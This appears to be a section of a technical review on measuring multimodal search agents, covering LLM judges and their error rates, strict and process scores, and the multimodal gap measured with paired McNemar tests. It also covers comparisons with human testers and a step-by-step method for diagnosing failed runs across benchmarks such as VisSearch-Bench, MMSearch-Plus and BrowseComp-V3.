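The boxes may still help, because the test could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points. Of Gemini's 66 changed answers, about 42 would have had to be newly correct to make chance an unlikely explanation. That would be a net gain of 18 questions, or 5.8 points.

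The run records are limited evidence that the boxes led to better image searches. Gemini enlarged part of an image and then searched with it in 5 of its 39 newly correct runs, and o3 did so in 1 of its 42. Across all its runs, o3 did an image search immediately after only 18 of 627 enlargements. Tao and colleagues think o3 often enlarged a region just to see it more clearly, which could be useful in itself. But o3 gained eight correct answers on the "easy" questions and lost three on the "difficult" ones, where a closer look should have helped most.

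The simplest improvement would be to run each set-up several times. Two runs without boxes would show how many answers change even when the harness stays the same. If that number is close to 66 for Gemini, the boxes did not cause most of the changes. Averaging several runs of each set-up would also make a small gain easier to detect. Wu and colleagues also ran each system once per task, so the smaller differences between ReAct and DeerFlow need the same caution.

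### Judging the final answer

Exact string matching would reject "a flügelhorn" when the reference answer is "flugelhorn", so most of these benchmarks use a language model to judge answers.

Judges' instructions vary widely in length. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-5.1 with a prompt of a few lines to judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. This probably works well for their benchmark, because its answers average 1.5 words. Wu and colleagues have to judge lists and tables, so their prompt gives detailed rules. The judge must accept common aliases but insist on exact file names, dates and identification numbers. It must reject a list that ends with a phrase like "the rest omitted", and it mustn't work out a total that the agent failed to give.

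The rules matter most when an agent hedges. If the answer is "a flugelhorn or possibly a cornet", Wu and colleagues' judge has to mark it wrong, because the agent hasn't ruled out the cornet. The shorter prompt has no rule for hedged answers, so the judge has to decide how to score them.

Tao and colleagues give their judge, GPT-4o, a set of acceptable answers for each question. They also checked its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. The more verdicts they checked, the more reassuring this is. If a tester checks 50 at random and finds no mistakes, the judge could still be wrong about 6% of the time.

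Even a few mistakes can distort a low score. Let *a* be the agent's true accuracy, *m* the share of correct answers that the judge rejects and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

If the true accuracy *a* is 25% and both error rates are 4%, the judge rejects correct answers to 1% of the questions and accepts wrong answers to 3%, so the measured accuracy is 27%. Agents give many more wrong answers than right ones on hard benchmarks, so checking the answers the judge accepted is especially important.

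If two set-ups share a judge and its error rates are the same for both, comparing their scores cancels most of the distortion. With these rates, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 9.2. Comparing scores from different papers is riskier. *DeepVoyager-VL* uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as its judge and also used it as the agent when testing the harness without summaries, so the model was marking its own answers. The drop in accuracy is probably still real, because the same judge marked both versions, but I'd trust the absolute scores less.

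Two people can check the judge by marking 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers without seeing its verdicts. This gives separate estimates of how many accepted answers are wrong and how many rejected answers are right. The tester should also look for answers that never reached the judge in full. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a program to extract the final answer from the model's response, so a model that formats its response wrongly could lose credit for a correct answer.

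### Requiring the evidence as well

An ordinary judge cannot tell a lucky guess from an answer the agent found. MM-BrowseComp's strict accuracy is meant to address this by also requiring the supporting evidence. Each question has a checklist of reasoning steps.

Suppose the checklist for the brass band question has four items: the band's name, the year it won, the page with the photograph, and the instrument next to the banner. An agent correctly answers "flugelhorn" and gives the band and the year, but cites no page. Its ordinary accuracy is 1, and its checklist score is 0.75 because it gave three of the four items. If all four are required, its strict accuracy is 0.

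Strict accuracy makes guessing much less likely to succeed, but it can also penalize an agent that looked at the right photograph and didn't mention where it was. A judge that reads only the response can't distinguish this agent from one that never saw the photograph. Checking the response against the saved tool calls would help, because they show whether the agent opened the page.

Strict and ordinary accuracy are also easy to confuse when comparing papers. Wu and colleagues use strict accuracy for MM-BrowseComp. *DeepVoyager-VL* describes a judge that checks only whether the answer is correct, so its MM-BrowseComp scores are presumably ordinary accuracy and likely to be higher for that reason alone.

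### Giving credit for partial answers

If question *i* has *m*ᵢ required findings and the agent gets *r*ᵢ of them right, its process score on that question is *r*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ. The process score for a benchmark of *N* questions is the average:

process score = (1/*N*) × Σ *r*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ

Suppose a question asks for the maker of each of ten items in a museum catalogue, and the agent gets nine right. Its process score is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0. An agent that names one maker correctly and then stops also has an accuracy of 0, but its process score is 0.1.

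Long lists make high accuracy very difficult. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each item right, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting a whole ten-item list right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For 30 items, the chance is about 4%.

VisSearch-Bench's set-wise tasks show this gap. With ReAct, GPT-5.5 had a process score of 44.10% but solved only 6 of the 68 tasks, an accuracy of 8.82%. Two open models solved more tasks with lower process scores. Kimi K3 solved 8 with a process score of 24.00%, and GLM-5.3-Flash solved 7 with 11.58%.

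If each solved task earned full process credit, GPT-5.5 averaged about 39% on the tasks it failed, Kimi about 14% and GLM just over 1%. GPT-5.5's unfinished work would be much more useful to a person who could complete the list. But GLM may have found more than its score reflects, because Wu and colleagues' evaluator reads only the final answer. An agent that finds seven makers and then replies that it couldn't complete the task may get no credit.

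Wu and colleagues' formula also differs from the scoring prompt they print for a table-matching task. That prompt uses an F1 score, which takes account of wrong entries as well as missing ones. With *N* rows in the reference table, *M* rows in the agent's table and *C* correct matches,

F1 = 2*C* / (*M* + *N*)

If a list has ten required rows and the agent submits ten rows with nine right, the fraction of required findings and F1 are both 0.9. If the agent submits 20 rows that include all ten correct ones, the fraction of required findings is 1, but F1 is 20/30, or about 0.67. F1 is better for lists because it doesn't reward an agent for including every candidate it found.

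### Right answers with wrong findings

Process score is usually higher than accuracy, but it can be lower when the agent reaches a correct answer from wrong findings. Suppose a question asks how many of ten paintings include a dog, and four do. The agent misses one dog and mistakes a fox in another painting for a dog, so it still answers "four". Its accuracy is 1, but its process score is 0.8 because it misjudged two of the ten paintings.

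An agent can also remember the answer and invent a path to it, or choose the wrong lighthouse, whose last keeper happened to leave in the same year. Sometimes the agent instead takes a valid route that the question writer hadn't thought of.

The judge may be responsible too. Wu and colleagues score accuracy and process in separate calls to the judge. On the look-alike tasks, Qwen3.5-397B with ReAct had an accuracy of 32.35% and a process score of 29.41%, a difference of one task. Kimi K3's process score was higher than its accuracy, also by one task. The two scores were identical for the other eight agent set-ups, which suggests that both calls were judging essentially the same short answer. If so, the two exceptions most likely arose because the judge reached different verdicts in its two calls.

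Two systems can have similar accuracy and very different process scores. On BrowseComp-V3, Gemini 3 Flash in OmniSeeker and Gemini 3 Pro in Google's product both answered about 23% of the questions correctly, but their process scores were 47.4% and 62.4%. Gemini 3 Pro apparently got further on the questions it failed. The scores don't show whether it did so by looking at images or by reading.

Process score gives every finding within a question the same weight, so an agent can score well without using the images. Suppose the brass band question has five required findings, four from text and one from the photograph. An agent that never sees the photograph can still score 0.8. To find out whether agents use visual evidence, the tester should label the findings that require an image and report a separate process score for them. Here, the agent would score 4 out of 4 on the text findings and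 0 out of 1 on the visual one.

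## Measuring the multimodal gap

The multimodal gap is the drop in correct answers when an agent has no access to images during the search. Measuring it requires a second run without that access. A process score for visual findings isn't enough, because it shows whether the agent extracted information from the images but not how many questions it would have answered correctly without them.

Papers on these benchmarks also compare agents' scores with published scores from BrowseComp and from human testers. Neither comparison can replace a second run in which only the images change, because a different benchmark or a human tester changes many other things too.

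### Removing images in stages

Wu and colleagues ran three open models on the 204 VisSearch-Bench tasks in the ReAct loop, with more visual access in each setting.

| Setting | Question's images | Text search and page reading | Image search and reverse image search | Retrieved images | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free | yes | no | no | none | no |
| Text-search | yes | yes | no | none | no |
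| Caption | yes | yes | yes | written descriptions | no |
| Full | yes | yes | yes | seen directly | yes |

In the caption setting, the agent can find images but can't see them. Instead, it reads a general description of each image, written by a separate call to the same model. An accurate description of the brass band portrait might be "a band in uniform posing with its instruments in front of a town hall", which leaves out the flugelhorn.

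The next table gives accuracy, with the number of tasks solved in brackets.

| Model | Text-search | Caption | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.88% (12) | 6.37% (13) | 7.35% (15) |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 8.33% (17) | 14.71% (30) | 15.69% (32) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.25% (25) | 19.12% (39) | 22.55% (46) |

The multimodal gap is 1.47 points for Qwen3.6, 7.35 for Qwen3.5 and 10.29 for DeepSeek. Because overall scores are low, the two larger gaps amount to nearly half of the tasks each model solved. Without visual access, DeepSeek's total fell from 46 tasks to 25 and Qwen3.5's from 32 to 17. DeepSeek solved only 4 tasks without tools, so text tools added 21 tasks and visual access added another 21.

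### Counting the answers that changed

Some of this difference could be luck. Since both runs use the same tasks, the tester can check this with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose results differ between the runs. It relies on the same coin-toss reasoning as the check on the numbered boxes.

When DeepSeek went from the full setting to text search, 26 correct answers became wrong and 5 wrong answers became correct, for a total of 31 changes. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

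p = 2 × [C(31,0) + C(31,1) + … + C(31,5)] / 2³¹ = 2 × 206,368 / 2,147,483,648 ≈ 0.0002

where C(31, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of 31. The table applies the same test to all the changes that Wu and colleagues published.

| Model | Change from full to | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | text-search | 26 | 5 | 0.0002 |
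| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | caption | 20 | 13 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | text-search | 20 | 5 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | caption | 10 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | text-search | 9 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | caption | 8 | 6 | 0.79 |

DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 clearly did worse with text search alone, even allowing for the possibility that one of six tests would give a low p-value by chance. The paired counts make the drop much easier to detect. A test that treated DeepSeek's 46 and 25 correct answers as coming from two unrelated sets of tasks would give a p-value of about 0.006, roughly thirty times that of the paired test. Reports of a multimodal gap should therefore include the numbers of tasks gained and lost as well as the totals.

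Qwen3.6 shows no clear difference, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't need images, because its true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +5 points. A gap can also be small because an agent fails to use its image tools, so removing them barely changes its score. Qwen3.6 solved only one look-alike task with ReAct. If it had solved 12, as it did with DeerFlow, and its text score had stayed the same, its gap would have been almost 7 points.

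### What else the text-search setting removes

In the text-search setting, the agent also cannot crop the question's picture or run a reverse image search on it. The gap therefore includes the value of these tools as well as the value of images found during the search.

The look-alike tasks probably account for a good part of the gap. None of the 16 models that Wu and colleagues tested without tools solved any of these 34 tasks, while the best agents with image tools solved 15. An agent with only text search has to describe an unfamiliar object, such as the grain cutter, and hope that a page uses similar words, whereas reverse image search may return the object's name at once.

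Some of the gap may therefore come from identifying what the starting picture shows, a use of images that Wu and colleagues found too limited in earlier benchmarks. The published text and caption scores combine all five task families, so they don't show how much. Scores for each family would help, and so would an extra run in which the agent can search with the question's images but gets back only page titles and addresses. The drop from the full setting to this run would then come from losing retrieved images and cropping.

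### Seeing an image or reading a description

All three models scored slightly higher in the full setting than in the caption setting, but none of the differences is clear. Across the three models, switching from the full setting to the caption setting lost 38 correct answers and gained 27. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

Wu and colleagues think a description may make it easier for the agent to keep track of many images but may omit a detail that matters when comparing them. With captions, DeepSeek gained 13 correct answers and lost 20, which fits this explanation but could also be ordinary variation between runs. A second full run would show how much the results vary.

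These results do not show that descriptions are as good as images. For DeepSeek, the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for captions to a 9-point advantage for direct viewing, and 9 points is almost as large as its whole multimodal gap. If the true difference is the 3.4 points observed, and answers change as often as DeepSeek's did, a tester would need about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

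Direct viewing has a slightly larger advantage in the process scores. Qwen3.5 solved only two more tasks in the full setting than with captions, but its process score rose from 25.42% to 32.43%. DeepSeek's rose from 36.33% to 39.47%, and Qwen3.6's from 19.21% to 23.25%. Perhaps the agents got more items right on long lists without completing them. Cropping may also have helped, because only the full setting allows it. A full run without the cropping tool would show how much cropping contributed.

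Most of the improvement over text search came with the captions, which added 14 of DeepSeek's 21 extra correct answers and 13 of Qwen3.5's 15. Paired counts for this step aren't available, but the improvement is probably real. Even in the very unlikely case that DeepSeek's 25 correct answers with text search and its 39 with captions were on entirely different tasks, p would be about 0.1.

The gain may not come from the captions, though. An agent that searches with the photograph of Tarnholm Lighthouse might find a page called "Tarnholm Lighthouse: a history", use the title and ignore the caption. The extra run with only titles and addresses would show how often this happens.

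General image descriptions, written without reference to the question, are better for measuring what the agent loses when it can't see the images. If the model describing the band portrait were given the question, it could report which instrument the woman by the banner is holding. The caption setting would then mostly test whether one model can find the relevant visual detail for another. The tester should publish the prompt used to produce the descriptions.

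### Why o3 gained nothing on MMSearch-Plus

Tao and colleagues found that adding image search to text search did not help o3 on MMSearch-Plus. The model answered 115 of the 311 questions correctly (37.0%) with text search and 112 (36.0%) in what they call the full setting. On the 239 questions that none of their models could answer without tools, it got 75 right (31.4%) with text search and 65 (27.3%) in the full setting.

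They take the second result as a sign that models still struggle to use image search well. That may be true, but a drop of ten questions isn't strong evidence. The paired counts aren't published, so suppose 60 answers changed between the two runs, 35 from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

The averages also combine gains in some subjects with losses in others. With image search, o3 answered 17 of the 40 film and television questions correctly, up from 12 without it. Its correct answers fell from 28 to 23 of the 64 geography questions and from 19 to 13 of the 54 sports questions.

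For the smaller set of 239 questions, however, Tao and colleagues write that image search helped o3 in sports. This is probably a labeling mistake. In their table, the percentages under "Tech" fit 41 questions and those under "Vlog" fit 30, but the whole benchmark has only 36 technology questions and 19 about vlogs. The results fit if the data columns are actually in alphabetical order. In that case, the gain was in film and television, where o3 went from 5 to 10 correct answers out of 30, and its sports score fell from 12 to 6 out of 41. That agrees with the results for the full benchmark. Even so, a gain of five answers with no losses would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and one such result among eight subjects isn't surprising.

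The most important reason why visual access might help on VisSearch-Bench and not here is probably that the two full settings differ. In Tao and colleagues' harness, o3 reads Gemini's summaries of the image results. This is closer to a caption setting, although Gemini tailors the summaries to the question.

Without the numbered boxes, o3 also had to use the whole picture in any image search, and the annotators had chosen pictures for which such searches work poorly. With the boxes, it scored 37.6% on the full set and 30.1% on the smaller one, still no clear improvement over text search.

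Image searches also replaced text searches, and a text round could include several queries but an image round only one. Sometimes o3 skipped an image search it needed. Many MMSearch-Plus questions turn into text searches once the agent knows what the picture shows, while VisSearch-Bench more often requires pictures from later in the search.

o3 could see the question's pictures in both settings. The same is true of the agents on VisSearch-Bench, except on the 17 tasks that start without an image. A small gap therefore doesn't mean that an agent could do without vision. In the text-search setting, o3 could still read a team's name off a shirt and type it into a search engine.

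To measure how much an agent depends on images in total, the tester also has to remove the question's images. This gives four runs, one for each combination of keeping or removing the question's images and keeping or removing the images retrieved during the search. If an agent loses 30 points without the question's images and 2 without the retrieved ones, that suggests the benchmark mainly tests whether the agent can identify the picture in the question.

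### Results for more models

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on the 169 VisBrowse-Bench questions, with text tools alone and with all five tools. They again kept the images in the questions in both conditions.

| Model | Text tools | All tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.9% | 41.4% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.6% | 23.1% | +6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.7% | 26.6% | +5.9 |
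| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.6% | 47.6% | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 27.8% | 32.5% | +4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 20.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 11.2% | 14.2% | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 28.4% | +2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 40.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.9% | 39.1% | +1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 18.3% | −5.4 |

The median gain is 3.5 points, or about six questions. Most of the individual gains are too small to distinguish from chance, but ten of the eleven models improved. If image tools made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about 1% of the time, so the tools probably help on this benchmark, though not by much for most models.

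Kimi K2.5's gain is statistically significant on its own. It answered 37 questions correctly with text tools and 70 with all tools, and p would be about 0.002 even if the two sets of correct answers didn't overlap. But its text score is suspiciously low. Kimi answered only one more question correctly with text tools than with no tools, compared with 25 more for Gemini 3 Pro and 26 more for Claude Opus 4.6. If Kimi had gained as much from text tools as the median model did, its multimodal gap would have been about 12 points instead of 19.5. A large gap can come from a poor text run as well as from good use of images.

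Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate with the image tools than without them. Zhang and colleagues say this is because it couldn't use image search properly. Another possible cause is the 15-turn limit. Their prompt allows only one tool call per turn, so every image search leaves one fewer turn for text searches. A tester could check this by giving the agent a separate allowance for image calls.

An agent that has every tool may also fail to look at the right picture. In the *Oppenheimer* run that Zhang and colleagues print, Claude Opus 4.6 writes that it will look more closely at a still of the lake scene to see who is wearing black, but it then calls the page reader, which returns a written summary of the page.

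An agent may also see an image but be unable to use it again. In *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a harness that numbers every image, including those from searches, web pages and crops, so that any later tool can work on it. For example, the agent can crop a mountain out of the question's photograph, search with the crop, and enlarge a sharper photograph from the results.

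They report that removing this ability to reuse images lowers performance most on tasks that need another look at an image. This test is useful because it removes only one way of using images, rather than all visual access.

Their comparison with an ordinary agent set-up is less specific to the effect of reusing images. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 24.8% in the ordinary set-up and 30.6% in the new harness before any extra training. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 24.4% in the ordinary set-up and 24.9% in the new harness. The new harness has nine tools, including one that runs Python code, so reusing images may explain only part of the larger model's gain.

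The clearest large gap is still the 17.5 points that Liang, Shu and colleagues' agent lost without video frames, because nearly all of that loss came after the search. Few experiments with photographs distinguish this well between losses in finding a source and losses in seeing what it shows.

### Why BrowseComp is the wrong baseline

Kimi K3 has the highest accuracy on VisSearch-Bench, 26.47%, and scores 91.2% on BrowseComp. Images are only one of many reasons for this 65-point difference. The largest gap that Wu and colleagues measured with the same tasks was about 10 points, though Kimi K3 wasn't one of the three models in that experiment and its own gap could be larger.

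A third of the VisSearch-Bench tasks require every item in a set to be right, whereas BrowseComp asks for a single short answer. Wu and colleagues also limit the agent to 60 tool calls, while in Kimi K3's BrowseComp run, its history was compressed after 300,000 tokens so that it could keep searching. A text-only test with long lists and the VisSearch-Bench limits would probably lower Kimi K3's score a good deal too.

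Scores vary just as widely among image benchmarks. Huang and colleagues list these results for GPT-5 with search tools:

| Benchmark | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| VDR-Bench | 17.6% |
| MMSearch-Plus | 28.5% |
| BrowseComp-VL | 57.6% |
| MMSearch | 62.7% |

GPT-5 scored 54.9% on BrowseComp, 37 points higher than on VDR-Bench and 8 points lower than on MMSearch. The first comparison would suggest that images hurt its performance, and the second that they help. Neither gap measures GPT-5's vision, because searching with the whole image helps much more on MMSearch than on VDR-Bench.

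The difference has also reversed over time. In 2025, Tao and colleagues criticized image benchmarks as too easy compared with BrowseComp. Text search has since improved so much that the same comparison now makes image benchmarks look hard. If this comparison measured the effect of images, it would mean that images helped agents in 2025 and hurt them in 2026.

A fairer comparison would give the same agent two versions of the same question. BrowseComp-VL suits this well because its questions began as text. One version could ask about "the designer of Tarnholm Lighthouse" and the other about "the designer of the object in the image". Any loss of accuracy on the second version would come from having to identify the lighthouse.

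This doesn't work for the question about matching railings, because a name can't replace the comparison. The tester could instead give the agent a note stating what the images show, such as which of the eight towers has the same railing as Tarnholm. Suppose an agent scores 12% with text search, 22% in the full setting and 60% with such notes. Its multimodal gap is 10 points, but it loses another 38 points because it fails to find the right images or misreads them.

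Those 38 points are much closer to what people mean by visual weakness. Such a difference can be large even when the multimodal gap is small, because an agent that can't interpret a photograph gains little from seeing one. To separate failures to find images from failures to interpret them, the tester can give the agent the right images without the notes, as Liang, Shu and colleagues did with videos.

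### Comparing agents with people

People scored 22.8% on MMSearch-Plus, below o3's 37.6% with the numbered boxes, but 68.03% on BrowseComp-V3, above the best system's 39.13%. The two results lead to opposite conclusions about whether agents have overtaken people, and most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions and ran the human tests.

Tao and colleagues had expert annotators spend 10 to 20 minutes on each task. *BrowseComp-V³* allowed up to 30 minutes, and participants could stop early if they couldn't reach a reliable answer. A longer limit matters most for long searches, where a person may run out of time with only one clue left to find.

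A rough calculation shows how much the extra time might be worth. Suppose people have the same chance of finding an answer in each minute they spend looking. If they solve 68% of questions in 30 minutes, then in 20 minutes they would solve

1 − (1 − 0.68)^(20/30) ≈ 53%

That is 15 points lower, but more than twice the human score on MMSearch-Plus. The assumption overstates the score under the shorter limit, because people rarely finish a long search in the first few minutes. Still, the time limit alone is unlikely to explain a 45-point difference.

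How the questions were checked probably explains more. BrowseComp-V3 kept questions that human verifiers could solve and dropped those that leading models found easy, which widens the human lead. The MMSearch-Plus annotators deliberately wrote questions outside their own knowledge and checked that they were solvable by testing them on models, which does little to ensure that a person can find the answer in 20 minutes.

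Expertise may also help little outside a participant's own field. The PhD-level participants in BrowseComp-V3 faced questions from 24 subfields, and a chemist has no advantage on a question about film posters. On the geography questions in MMSearch-Plus, people with a browser scored 20.3%, while o3 scored 31.2% without any tools. o3 could presumably recognize many places that the annotators had never seen. Someone who knew the region might have done better than both o3 and the annotators.

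People and agents also spend their time differently. Tao and colleagues report that o3 could continue for more than ten rounds and reason over about 50 retrieved items. A person who opened 50 pages in 20 minutes would have 24 seconds for each. An agent that beats people under a 20-minute limit may just be faster at solving problems they could solve with more time. A fair comparison should therefore state the time, number of searches and cost for both.

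In *BrowseComp-V³*, people had the most trouble with text search, which the paper attributes to limited attention and the volume of reading. All the models had the most trouble combining information from text and images. This breakdown by skill is better evidence of a visual weakness in the models than the 29-point difference in overall accuracy, because it compares different skills on the same benchmark.

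The paper also found that people's accuracy dropped sharply as search paths got longer, while the models' accuracy declined more gradually. It suggests that models compensate with knowledge from training when searches are difficult. That is plausible, but the models' accuracy started much lower and had less room to fall. The 30-minute limit would also have affected people most on the longest searches.

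The two groups look more alike on process scores. People averaged 82.93% of the required findings, and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's web product averaged 66.05%. Assuming every solved question earned full process credit, people got about 47% of the findings on the questions they failed, and GPT-5.2 got about 44%. The main difference is that people finished more of their searches.

None of these comparisons includes the text-search setting, where human testers would be especially useful. A participant could see the question's image and read web pages in a browser that blocks all other pictures. People are usually good at reading a photograph once they have found it, so if they did just as well with the pictures blocked, the questions probably don't require those pictures. If people lost 30 points and an agent lost only 2, the agent probably made little use of the pictures when it had them.

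## Finding out why an agent failed

The multimodal gap shows how much an agent gains from images, but not why it can still fail when it has them. A wrong answer to the brass band question could mean that the agent never found the photograph, mistook the flugelhorn for a cornet, or looked at the wrong band. Each of these errors needs a different fix. The tester can usually tell them apart by reading the run's record of the model's stated reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

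### Reading a failed run

Finding out why an agent failed starts with checking that its tool calls worked. Tao and colleagues counted 421 invalid image-search calls by Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, all in 45 of the 311 MMSearch-Plus tasks, or about nine per affected task. A reader can't judge the model's vision from these calls.

Then ask five questions in order:

1. Did the agent find the right image? If not, the image appears nowhere in the search results or on the pages it opened. The queries often show why. They may name the wrong band, or include so many details that no page matches.
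2. Did the image reach the model? The record can contain an image's address, or a summary of its page, without the image itself. A typical sign is a call to the page reader with a goal like "see which instrument she is holding", followed by a paragraph of text.
3. Did the model read the image correctly? Here the image did reach the model, but the model's description of it is wrong. The tester has to look at the same image, at the size the model received.
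4. Did the agent tie the image to the right entity? The description may be accurate, but of a portrait from the wrong year. Look for a step where "this may be the 1987 contest" becomes "this is the 1987 contest" with no new evidence in between.
5. Did the agent keep the finding until the answer? If not, the correct instrument is somewhere in the record, and the final answer omits or contradicts it.

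The diagnosis is the first question whose answer is "no". *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks with scientific papers, uses a similar rule. It attributes each failed run to the first error in that run and treats later mistakes as consequences of that error.

Failures at the fifth question may not involve images. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a browsing benchmark built around Korean topics, reports that many failures begin after the agent has retrieved the evidence it needs. Some agents stick with a wrong candidate answer or lose track of a condition in the question. Others search sensibly but never produce a usable answer.

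### Two published failures

Zhang and colleagues show a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 gets almost everything right. The question's picture includes a gray SUV whose brand "launched a new collection" in August 2023. The agent must name the color of the tie the brand's ambassador wears in the poster for his 2025 world tour.

The agent crops the image to the SUV, then to its badge, and recognizes the Chinese carmaker Changan. A reverse image search confirms the model. After some confusion over whether "collection" means clothes, the agent uses text searches to find Qiyuan, a brand Changan launched that August, and the brand's ambassador, the singer Jay Chou. An image search for his tour poster returns three results.

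The agent then writes that it will visit the first result to see the poster clearly, and sends the image's address to the page reader. The page reader returns a written summary that mentions a blue brocade jacket, a circus backdrop and a snow globe. The summary also says that the tie's color can't be determined because the text doesn't mention a tie. The agent reasons that the tie probably matches the jacket and answers "blue", but the reference answer is "black".

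Zhang and colleagues say that the agent found the key evidence, so the answer to the first question is probably yes, although a tour can have several posters and the printed record doesn't show whether this one includes the black tie. The run most likely fails at the second question, because the image search returned titles and addresses and the agent never describes a tie it has seen. The agent did describe new details after each crop, so cropping the poster would probably have shown it the picture. It had used 12 of its 15 turns.

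A page reader that returns the picture when given an image's address might have changed this answer, while better vision might not have. The tester can check by restarting the saved run at this step with the poster in view. If the agent answers "black", the diagnosis was right. If it still answers "blue", it also has trouble reading the poster.

A run from VisSearch-Bench fails at the fourth question instead. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, running in DeerFlow, part of an old topographic map. The agent had to identify the map, find the current name of a canyon on it, and name the national monument at that location. A text search turned up a 1969 map of Mondovi, Washington, whose description mentions a gravel pit and a canyon with the same old name. DeerFlow's research report called this map an exact match, although the agent hadn't obtained an image of it to compare with the original.

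Later, an official list of renamed places included a canyon in Arizona, but the agent kept searching around Mondovi. It settled on a canyon there and reported that it couldn't determine the national monument, which should have been a reason to reconsider the map.

In both failed look-alike runs that Wu and colleagues present, the agent had already retrieved the correct object, so more searching probably wouldn't have helped. One agent relied instead on written descriptions of a similar camera accessory, and the other kept its first interpretation of the object's parts.

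### Skipped searches and unused crops

Tao and colleagues gave one label to each wrong answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMSearch-Plus in the full setting without numbered boxes. They labeled 51.1% (about 120 answers) "no relevant information found" and 11.5% (about 27) "hallucination". They use "hallucination" for cases where the model settles on a wrong event from memory, and then either doesn't search or dismisses pages that contradict it.

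The larger category is better at describing how a run ended than at explaining why. Tao and colleagues mostly blame noisy or overly specific queries. But a query can also be wrong because the model misread a number on a shirt, and a page summary can leave out the one useful line. Stopping early may also contribute. In the runs with numbered boxes, Gemini always answered by its ninth step, although it was allowed 20.

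The cause is clearer for o3's failures on the "easy" questions. The model answered 23 questions correctly when image results were supplied but incorrectly when it chose its own tools. Tao and colleagues inspected ten of these failures. In nine, o3 ran no image search, apparently treating the picture as already understood. In the tenth, it found relevant sources but made a reasoning error at the end.

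Choosing its own tools also helped o3 on some easy questions. Its total fell only from 60 to 51 of the 94, so it must have gained about 14 correct answers while losing 23. A harness could keep most of the correct answers from both setups by running one whole-image search automatically and then letting the agent choose its tools.

Other models also skip reverse image searches. Every VisBrowse-Bench question comes with a picture, but Qwen3-VL-235B made none, and Qwen3-VL-Plus made only about 20 in 169 questions. Qwen3-VL-Plus still scored 32.5%, while GPT-5.1, which averaged roughly one search per question, scored 23.1%. A skipped search is a reason to read the run's transcript, but it isn't always why the agent failed.

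Agents also differ in what they do after enlarging part of a picture. On MMSearch-Plus, the next call was an image search in these shares of cases:

| Model | Enlargements | Followed at once by an image search | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 134 | 34 | 25.37% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 142 | 15 | 10.56% |
| o3 | 627 | 18 | 2.87% |

Gemini's rate is almost nine times o3's, but Gemini made only about twice as many of these searches. The rates differ so much mainly because o3 enlarged pictures far more often, about twice per question. The count also covers only the next call, so it misses searches where an agent enlarges two regions, compares them and then searches with the better one.

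### Reading the words and searching for them

When a picture contains words, o3 and Gemini usually read them and search for them as text. This helps because search engines index words precisely, and the pages they return may also contain the next fact the agent needs.

Searching for words that appear in an image makes sense when they are legible and rare. If a bass drum is printed with "Tarnholm Silver Band", searching for that name leads directly to the band, but searching for "Champions" or the drum maker's name doesn't.

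Searching for text read from an image works badly when some of the letters are hidden, for example by a player's elbow, because the agent may search for a name that doesn't exist. In the record, this can look like a series of queries that differ only in spelling. Searching with a crop of the image is then worth trying, since an emblem's shape and colors can produce a match even when the words are unreadable.

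Tao and colleagues observed that the model ran image searches on lettering mainly when it seemed unsure of the exact words or was trying to use the layout or font. That is roughly the right policy, but it works only if the model can detect when it might be wrong. There is reason to doubt that it can, because o3 skipped image searches on easy questions.

### Do the labels differ, or the models?

*BrowseComp-V3* instead reports that the most common errors across the four models it analyzes are in perception and visual grounding (connecting words to the right part of an image). Proprietary models make fewer of these errors than open ones, and long-range planning is the main limit for the strongest models.

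So agents seem to fail mostly at finding things on MMSearch-Plus and at seeing things on BrowseComp-V3. Some of this difference may be real, because the questions, models and harnesses all differ. But much of it could come from the labels alone. The Jay Chou run could count as a grounding failure, because the agent didn't extract the color from the poster. It could also count as a hallucination, or as "no relevant information found", since the page summary contained nothing about a tie. Gemini's early stopping could equally count as poor planning.

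Error counts also depend on whether a benchmark labels each step or each run. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of long research tasks, labels every required step that lacks support, using categories from MM-BrowseComp. These include "visual hallucination" (describing something that isn't in the image) and "knowledge override" (ignoring visual evidence in favor of memory). In 2,550 runs by 25 systems, 17,409 of 30,775 required steps lacked support. Runs with at least one such step averaged almost eight, whereas *EpiBench* would count one error for each of those runs. An agent that chooses the wrong band early may get a label for every step that follows.

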